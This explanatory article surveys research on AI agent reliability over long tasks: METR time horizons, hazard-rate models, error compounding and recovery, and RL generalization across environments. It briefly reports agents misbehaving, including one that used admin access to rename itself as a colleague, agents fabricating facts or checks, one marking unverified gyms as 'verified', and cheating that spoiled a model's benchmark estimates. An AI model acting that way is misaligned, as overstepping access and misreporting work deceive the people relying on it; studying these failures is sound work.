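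OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These horizons imply a β of about 0.8, and the resulting curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

GPT-5's two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, though people often misread it as how long GPT-5 worked. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would need less time.

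The figures also don't carry over to other kinds of work, so they show little about generalization. A later METR note on the measure's limits reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually, partly because agents perceive screens poorly. Agents also did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original task set.

### What a 50% success rate consists of

METR tested GPT-5 near its 50% horizon, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This puts it between an agent that always solves the same tasks and one that has the same chance of success on every task.

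So only some of GPT-5's failures at this length came from inconsistency. On the third of tasks that it always failed, another attempt probably would not have helped. The more likely problem was a lack of ability or a scaffold that didn't suit the task.

GPT-5 solved a third of the tasks every time, but it attempted each one only a handful of times. An agent that succeeds on a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding in six runs out of six. That third therefore probably includes some tasks that GPT-5 would sometimes fail in daily use.

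### From two hours to a working week

METR has had to keep adding longer tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others take. The new set raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 minutes to 214 with no change to the model.

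Within weeks, the new task set was also nearly too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take this number literally. A few tasks could change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set. Cheating can also make a horizon hard to estimate, and because of it METR (2026) considered none of its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

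On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. On tasks that a program can check, the length of task models can finish is still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

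That is about twice the pace in METR's original chart, where horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the January data, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was already down to 131 days, or 4.3 months.

Horizons at 80% are much shorter than those at 50%, and on METR's standard curve the gap seems to have widened.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
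|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | about 1/4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | about 1/5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | about 1/10 |

Between the first agent and the last, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. The gap would widen like this if reliability were falling behind capability, but the estimates come from different versions of the task set and the fitting method, and METR's March analysis suggests that much of the widening is an artifact.

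Occasional failures on very easy tasks distort these estimates. METR's formula assigns almost no probability to such failures when an agent is strong, so fitting even a few of them makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

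METR also tried giving all agents the same β. This version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the alternatives, including the standard curve with a separate β for each agent. It estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 35 minutes for 80%. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon for every agent, as it was for GPT-5.

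### Ord's half-life model

The simplest explanation for why success falls with length is that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed this soon after METR published its first results. The chance of failing at a given point in a task, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate, measured per minute of the time a person would need. Its chance of success is then

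p = 0.5^(t/h).

The 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Ord proposed that a long task may be a chain of smaller ones, where a mistake in any of them ruins the result. The chance of completing the whole task would then be the product of the chances of completing each part, so it would decline exponentially as tasks get longer. This would also suggest that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own did, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two.

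Under this model, the horizon at success rate p is h × ln(p) / ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. The horizon is about a third of h for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict. In METR's data, they had fallen to about 50% for tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they should have been about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He also noted that the slower decline could arise because the data combine people of different abilities. Successes on long tasks come mostly from the stronger performers, so the average declines more slowly than any one person's success rate would.

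A mixture of easy and hard tasks would have the same effect on an agent's curve, as Ord acknowledged. GPT-5's results suggest that this effect is large. If GPT-5 had the same constant hazard rate on every task, its chance of success on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours would range from 63% down to 40%. It would then succeed in all six runs on fewer than 7% of those tasks and fail in all six on fewer than 5%. METR found that each happened on about a third of the tasks. The half-life may describe the average well, but a steady risk per minute doesn't explain why GPT-5's failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

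### Hazard rates that fall as a task goes on

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change of mind to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution. This is a standard tool for studying how long patients survive or machines last, and it adds a shape parameter, k, to Ord's formula:

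p = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and rises over time if k is above 1, as it does with aging. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and around 0.6 for most. For people, it was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout a task, but nearly the same k as older models.

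Ord noted that a better fit alone would have proved little, because adding a parameter always lets a curve fit the data more closely. He was persuaded because k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model.

For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate raises success rates on long tasks but lowers them on short ones, because lower risk later in a task must be offset by higher risk early on. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, the Weibull formula gives its horizon at success rate p as 40 × (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/k) hours.

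| For a 50% horizon of 40 hours | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.5 seconds |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |

The last column is a reason to be careful with all of these figures. An engineer who can complete half of all week-long projects can surely do jobs longer than 1.5 seconds with 99% success. The human k comes mostly from much longer tasks, and applying the formula to such short ones makes little sense. The human k may also be too low. According to the METR author's note, the people METR timed often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, and such failures would make human success look less dependent on length than it is.

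The same problem affects the agents' 99% horizons. Ord reports that METR's curve and the Weibull are similar overall and that METR's fits the data slightly better, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. The exact gap depends on how the curves are fitted. If METR's formula is made to match the 40-hour and 6-hour horizons in the table, it gives a 99% horizon of nearly five minutes, compared with two minutes for the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR's own comparison in March doesn't settle which curve is better either, since the Weibull predicted unseen tasks about as well as METR's standard curve.

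### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, according to the METR author. The number is so large because an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 60% chance of getting through 50 different tasks without a failure, but only about a 5% chance of getting through 300. METR's January set had 228 tasks in total, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

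Running the same few tasks thousands of times would show how consistent the agent is on those tasks, but the set might not include the kind of task it would fail in real use. A test of 99% reliability therefore has to test generalization too.

Measuring a 99% time horizon requires a benchmark in which far fewer than 1% of the tasks are faulty. If 2% of the tasks are impossible to pass, no agent can score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Few benchmarks are likely to have so few faulty tasks, and τ-bench certainly did not. METR adds that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them accurately.

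Some success rates may be out of reach however short the task. In its March analysis, METR tried a curve capped at 99.5%, on the assumption that an agent always has some chance of failing even a trivial task. It took the idea from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. The capped curve predicted unseen tasks about as well as the standard one. An agent with such a cap would have no 99.9% horizon, so it could never reach the third of Karpathy's nines by taking on shorter tasks.

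This matters most when nobody checks the work. The METR author estimates that some tasks, where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. Suppose a company leaves the agent with the 40-hour horizon to do 1,000 half-hour jobs overnight. With a constant hazard rate, about 9 of them would fail. With a k of 0.6, about 49 would. Unless the company can test each result automatically, it won't know which jobs failed.

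A company in this position would learn more from checking the agent's results on a few hundred of its own past jobs than from any published time horizon. The check would give it a failure rate it could use for similar work, at least until the work changed.

### Are the 80% horizons right?

The 80% horizon has weaker support than the 50% horizon, and the METR author describes it as something of an afterthought. METR calculates both from the same curve, which has only two parameters, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

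One critic thinks METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. If an agent has a 98% chance of success on an easy one-hour task, 80% on an average one and 20% on a hard one, its success rate on a task picked at random from the three is only 66%. It would reach 80% on random tasks only if they were much shorter. The reanalysis puts the best agent's 80% horizon at around six minutes for random tasks and about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes.

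One of METR's authors replied below the post that METR fits its curve to every run on every task, including hard ones, so its results are already closer to the random-task figure. The critic withdrew the claim that METR's figures describe tasks of average difficulty, but still doubted that METR's curve could capture the spread in difficulty without modeling it explicitly.

A statistician who works with METR agreed that success on a random task is the right thing to measure, but the statistician's own model of this kind gave recent agents 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician thinks this model and the critic's probably disagree because METR has only guessed the length of many tasks. If METR guesses that a task takes an hour when it takes five, the task will seem unusually hard for its supposed length. The critic's model treats such errors as real differences in difficulty,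 while the statistician's leaves out the guessed tasks when calculating horizons.

The statistician's argument is stronger, because errors in the guesses are not evidence of how agents would do on tasks of known length. METR's March analysis also supports longer 80% horizons. Using other reasonable curves raises them by up to 100% for recent models, and correcting for errors in task length adds perhaps 20%. But everyone involved is using METR's tasks, so the 80% horizon could still be much shorter on messier work.

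*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) may help explain why the estimates are so far apart. It re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Many 80% horizons from 2025 are in or near this 2-to-30-minute range, where difficulty rises so little that a small change in the estimated success rate can change the horizon a lot.

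### Does the trend hold at higher success rates?

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50%. Its main evidence is that the 50% and 80% trends are similar. In the original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curves, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The success of the version with a common β is better evidence, because if every agent's curve has the same steepness, horizons at all success rates must grow at the same pace. But that result depends mostly on tasks where agents succeed a fair amount of the time, so it can't be used to tell whether the rare failures on easy tasks are becoming rarer at the same rate.

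The growth rate holds up well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) reworked METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

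ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those people's fast times would make the hard tasks look shorter than they are, which could change the doubling time. The check also covers only human times, so it does not show which curve is right for very high success rates.

Even if METR is right about the trend, agents reach high success rates on tasks of a given length much later than they reach 50%. Ord estimated in 2025 that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, assuming a constant hazard rate and a doubling time of seven months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay shrinks to about 22 months. With that same doubling time and a k of 0.6, the delay is about three years, so if agents can finish a week's work half the time in late 2026, their successors would finish it 99%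 of the time in late 2029.

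## How errors spread in long runs: a controlled experiment and 95 failed runs

METR's time horizons show that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but they don't show what goes wrong during those tasks. Ord's half-life model assumes a constant risk of failure, so it doesn't account for mistakes that make later ones more likely or for agents sometimes repairing their mistakes.

### The per-step formula

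The constant-risk model can also count steps instead of minutes. If an agent has an independent chance p of getting each of n steps right, it gets through the whole run without an error with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to a target success rate s and solving for n gives the length of run at which the agent just meets the target:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls to 50% after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes about 693 steps.

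Small errors ruin long runs. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, an agent finishes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the same formula. When p is close to 1, the run length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly ln(2) / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles that length. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the run length by ten. Scores on short tests could therefore level off while the length of tasks that models can finish keeps growing exponentially.

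The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only to build intuition, and their experiment shows that p does not stay constant.

### An experiment with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a long plan, separately from whether they can make one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to decide what to do next, and the dictionary contained all the knowledge it needed.

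A turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore did not automatically make later turns wrong.

The first tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would fail that often only if it got at most about 95.5% of turns right, which is well below a near-perfect start. Accuracy on individual turns did decline as the runs went on.

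Models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly when either was the whole task. The trouble came from also having to keep the total up to date. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a similar weakness. When researchers inserted extra blocks of text into a model's context, the model lost track of a counter that it wrote down and read back at every step, but its work within each step suffered far less.

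### Do earlier errors cause later ones?

Accuracy might decline because the conversation gets longer, or because it accumulates the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both causes mattered. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer. Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, they could rule out harder steps in some runs as the cause of the further drop.

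Larger models completed more turns. The largest ones, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history had no errors, so scale had largely solved the problem of length. But these models still showed self-conditioning, meaning they did worse as the errors in their history increased.

Reasoning before each answer stopped earlier errors from lowering accuracy, at least on this task. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason first were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. The training may have taught them to complete the task rather than continue the pattern of earlier answers. The software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped. Asking Gemma3 models, which lacked this training, to think step by step did not remove the effect.

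Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning, but its reasoning counterpart, R1, could add over 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If errors at each step are independent, this implies that GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps.

Reasoning probably doesn't remove the effect on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The new attempts repeated the structure of the old errors, and neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking eliminated the problem. The two studies disagree, perhaps because a failed solution gives a model a whole mistaken approach to copy, while a wrong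 total gives it little to copy.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household test ALFWorld resembled it. These figures are rough because people can disagree about whether a given step was a mistake.

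### Hiding the history

If a model's old errors cause new ones, developers could stop showing it those errors. In the adding task, models lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns. They didn't need the earlier turns because the latest total contains everything that matters from them. But an agent handling a refund may need something the customer wrote 40 messages ago.

Hiding the history also makes errors harder to repair. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had models solve puzzles one move at a time, with a separate call for each move that showed only the current position. This generally worked better than solving the whole puzzle in one response, but after a wrong move, the next call contained no sign of the mistake.

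In one of the puzzles, Checkers Jumping, the model must swap two blocks of pieces. Most moves were easy, but in a few positions o4-mini and GPT-5.2 failed more than half the time. A majority vote over several attempts doesn't help in such a position. If a model is right 30% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, a majority vote of three attempts is right only 22% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé had more success when the model looked eight moves ahead at difficult points and they combined its predictions from neighboring positions. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves. When it handled each move in complete isolation, it failed beyond 11 pieces on each side, or 143 moves. The model needed enough context to detect a contradiction, but not the whole history.

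### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

In one test, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use this run to show how a failure can begin long before anyone would notice it. To find out how common this is, they studied 95 other failed runs from two public collections, almost all of them attempts by teams of agents to answer research questions. Anthropic's model Claude read the full record of each run and filled in a 38-field form covering where the first harmful error entered, how it spread, whether anything contradicted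 it and what might have stopped it. Claude had to tie each event to a specific step.

The errors usually entered early. In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the median error entered 18% of the way through. In 42% of all 95 runs, the agent had enough information but made a wrong decision. In another 26%, it made something up, such as a fact or a check it never carried out. In 11%, it misread or overlooked results.

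This early onset fits the falling hazard rates that Ord described for METR's tasks. But failed runs often end in a long loop, and the added length makes the first error appear earlier as a percentage of the run.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. In 60 of those 68 runs (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually the agents didn't mention the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on anyway. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

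An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief, so they returned to the same loop. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule that the agent would have followed again.

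Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their results make agents look worse at recovery than they are. An agent that fully repairs its error will often succeed, and its run would be missing from the sample. Even the failed runs contain some repairs. People had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 of these runs, and in 11 they chose an earlier step than Claude did. Most of those earlier steps were real errors that the agents fixed before a different error caused the failure.

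Another weakness is that Claude was the only annotator. The entry point it chose was within one step of the human label in 52 of the 88 runs, although Claude and the human annotators answered slightly different questions. Wang and colleagues did not have people check the other fields, and they expect that a human check would change some of the error-type labels.

Both collections also date from 2025, so they contain no agents built on 2026 models. Some failures were partly due to the surrounding software. In 16 of the 29 runs by a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter blocked a request, and the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

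### Making the same tasks longer

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly success declines as tasks grow, which studying failed runs cannot show. They started with tasks that agents could do and added more parts. They collected over 3,100 runs with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms.

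In each domain, success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions on websites and with the robot arms, and later with operating systems and databases. But for the website and operating-system tests, the researchers chose starting tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and if so, the results exaggerate how much of the later decline came from length.

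With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks got longer. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96.3% to 25.9%, 11.1% and 3.7%. These percentages are consistent with nine tasks at each length and three attempts per task, so they are imprecise.

Still, the declines are much steeper than independent errors would produce. Independent errors would take GPT-5-mini from 92.6% to 40.7% only if the second set of tasks had about 12 times as many parts as the first. Claude Sonnet 4's first drop would require about 36 times as many. Adding a part evidently made the rest of the task harder, perhaps because the model had to track more objects. The models also had to write the whole plan in advance and got no feedback on what the arms did, so they could not correct mistakes.

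A language model sorted the failures into seven types. Poor planning, lost information and neglected instructions accounted for a large share. For example, an agent told to buy only new products set the right filter but much later put a refurbished product in the cart, though the instruction was still in its context. The model's labels agreed well with a human expert's on 40 runs (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two human experts agreed less with each other (κ = 0.61), so the boundaries between the types are somewhat unclear.

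*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* concludes that larger models alone are unlikely to fix these problems. Its evidence is thin because it tested only two models, both from 2025, and did not compare model sizes. Sinha and colleagues did compare sizes and found that larger models lasted longer, and the time horizons METR measures have grown a lot since 2025. The sharp drops are stronger evidence that the per-step formula is too simple than that progress will stall.

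After surveying 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reach a similar view of the formula in *The Horizon Gap*, calling independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". One of their examples is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a destructive loop and rarely got out. These collapses showed no clear link to the model's context filling up.

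Results like these split into runs that go well and runs that go very badly, and an average error rate per step can't distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues say nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a collapse. They base this conclusion on a fairly small part of their survey, the 103 papers that dealt with theory, limits and safety.

### Why recovery matters as much as the error rate

The per-step formula treats every error as fatal. Suppose instead that an agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting harm. The chance of a fatal error at each step is then e(1 − r), and the run length at 50% success is approximately

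n = ln(2) / (e(1 − r)).

| Errors per step | Share repaired | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 69 |
| 1% | 50% | 138 |
| 1% | 90% | 693 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 198 |
| 2% | 95% | 693 |

Repairing 90% of errors lengthens runs as much as making 90% fewer errors. The agent in the last row makes four times as many errors as the one above it but lasts three and a half times as long. A test of single steps would wrongly rank it below the other agent.

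Real agents probably gain even more from fixing errors quickly, because an uncorrected error can lead to others. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step, but only 3.0% after a correct one. When agents operated a computer through its screen, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Unlike the results from planting errors in the adding task, these figures don't prove that one error caused the next, because errors would also cluster if some tasks, or some stretches of a task, were harder.

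The same study found that agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. Weaker models recover less often. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, corrected all its errors in only 14% of the runs that contained any.

### Recovery depends on noticing the error

Agents recover much more often when they get feedback that they have failed. *SkillHorizon* (2026) gave five models up to seven further checks after a failed one, and they fixed the problem 87.9% of the time on the smallest workloads and 73.0% of the time on workloads about 16 times larger. Long runs therefore cause more errors and make them harder to fix.

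Such recoveries can be slow. In a survival simulation called *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually got past explicit errors, but one placed seven structures only after the game had rejected 468 invalid locations. The agents had more trouble when no error message prompted them, for example when they had to prepare several stages in advance.

Errors often go unnoticed in long computer tasks. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined workflows of more than 60 steps across several applications. Most failures came from bad decisions or from losing track of progress, and few came from wrong clicks. These mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the last step. The researchers then had agents continue from their own failed runs, without any hint that something was wrong. None recovered when they resumed 25 steps into the failure.

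That study also suggests that recovery is partly separate from general ability. Two models differed by 48.8 percentage points in how often they completed tasks from a clean start, but by only 2.8 points in how often they noticed that an inherited run had gone wrong. Chen and colleagues cite an older comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%. But the stronger model's few errors were probably harder, and after corrections it would still have been right about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5.

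Developers can also build error checking into the scaffold. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three copies of the same model. A manager keeps a record of the task and assigns one piece at a time. An executor does that piece without seeing the history of earlier ones. An auditor then inspects the files or the screen, and the manager marks the piece as complete only if the auditor finds evidence that it is. This targets the failure in the gym example, where an agent accepted an unchecked claim.

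With Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus, this scaffold raised the success rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, which combines screen and command-line work, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model was the same in each comparison, so some of a model's apparent unreliability on long tasks depends on how engineers organize the work. The headline results don't show how much each change contributed, and running three roles takes extra computation. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop tasks, the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's success rate from 20.0% to 34.3% on a subset of the tasks, but Qwen 3.7-Plus still failed more than nine in ten tasks on the full set.

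## Training agents in one environment and testing them in another

A record of a failed run rarely shows whether the agent had practiced similar tasks, so it can't show how much poor generalization contributed to the failure. Experiments that train an open model in one simulated environment and test it in another give better evidence. Researchers know exactly what practice the agent has had, though not everything in the text that the model's developers trained it on beforehand.

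### How agents learn from practice

A training environment is a program that receives an agent's actions, returns text describing what happened, and scores the result. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward.

A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is

A = (R − m) / s,

where R is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful runs more likely and those in the failed runs less likely.

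If all eight attempts fail, GRPO has no successful run to compare them with, so the agent learns nothing. Researchers therefore often begin with supervised training, in which the agent learns to imitate recorded runs. GRPO also reinforces everything the agent did in a successful run, including habits that work only in the training environment.

The studies below mostly use a handful of text-based environments:

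- ALFWorld is a simulated home in which the agent types commands such as "open fridge" to find, clean, heat and move objects.
- SciWorld is a simulated laboratory with similar but more numerous commands and longer experiments.
- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes across a grid onto targets without getting them stuck.
- WebShop is an online shop in which the agent looks for a product that fits a description.
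- SearchQA asks questions that the agent answers with a search engine.
- TextCraft has the agent craft items from the game Minecraft.
- BabyAI gives instructions such as "go to the yellow ball" in a small grid world.

A test can differ from training in several ways. The test tasks may be harder versions of the training tasks, such as Sokoban with more boxes. They may be a new type of task in the same environment, such as cooling food when the agent has only practiced heating it. The whole environment may also be new, with different actions and observations. The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers for using the same term, "environment scaling", for more runs, more tasks under the same rules, and new worlds with new rules. It argues that performance often collapses when the rules change.

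### Harder tasks in the same environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in five of these environments (all except SciWorld and Sokoban). They divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, according to how often the untrained 7B model succeeded, and trained agents on one group at a time. The 7B model's average scores on the hard test tasks were:

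| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, training on easy tasks produced over 90% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. The share was lowest in SearchQA, at about 64%.

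This result is less impressive than it looks, because "hard" only means that the untrained model often failed the task. A model unfamiliar with an environment will fail many tasks that need no special skill, and training on easy tasks can teach it the commands and the layout. After training on BabyAI's easy tasks, the 3B model needed 4.2 turns per task on average instead of 10.8.

Agents also seem to lose little performance when the facts of their environment change but the rules stay the same. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in a fictional world and tested them in a newly generated one of the same size. The agents scored as well in the new world as in the original at every level of difficulty, so they can't have been relying on memorized facts.

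### New types of task

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on four of ALFWorld's six task types and kept the other two for testing. They compared the success rates of an untrained model, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained with their own method, meta-reinforcement learning.

| Task type | Untrained | Ordinary training | Meta-reinforcement learning |
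|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 91.9% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Examine an object under a light | 52.9% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean an object and put it away | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| Heat an object and put it away | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Cool an object and put it away (unseen) | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Put away two objects (unseen) | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

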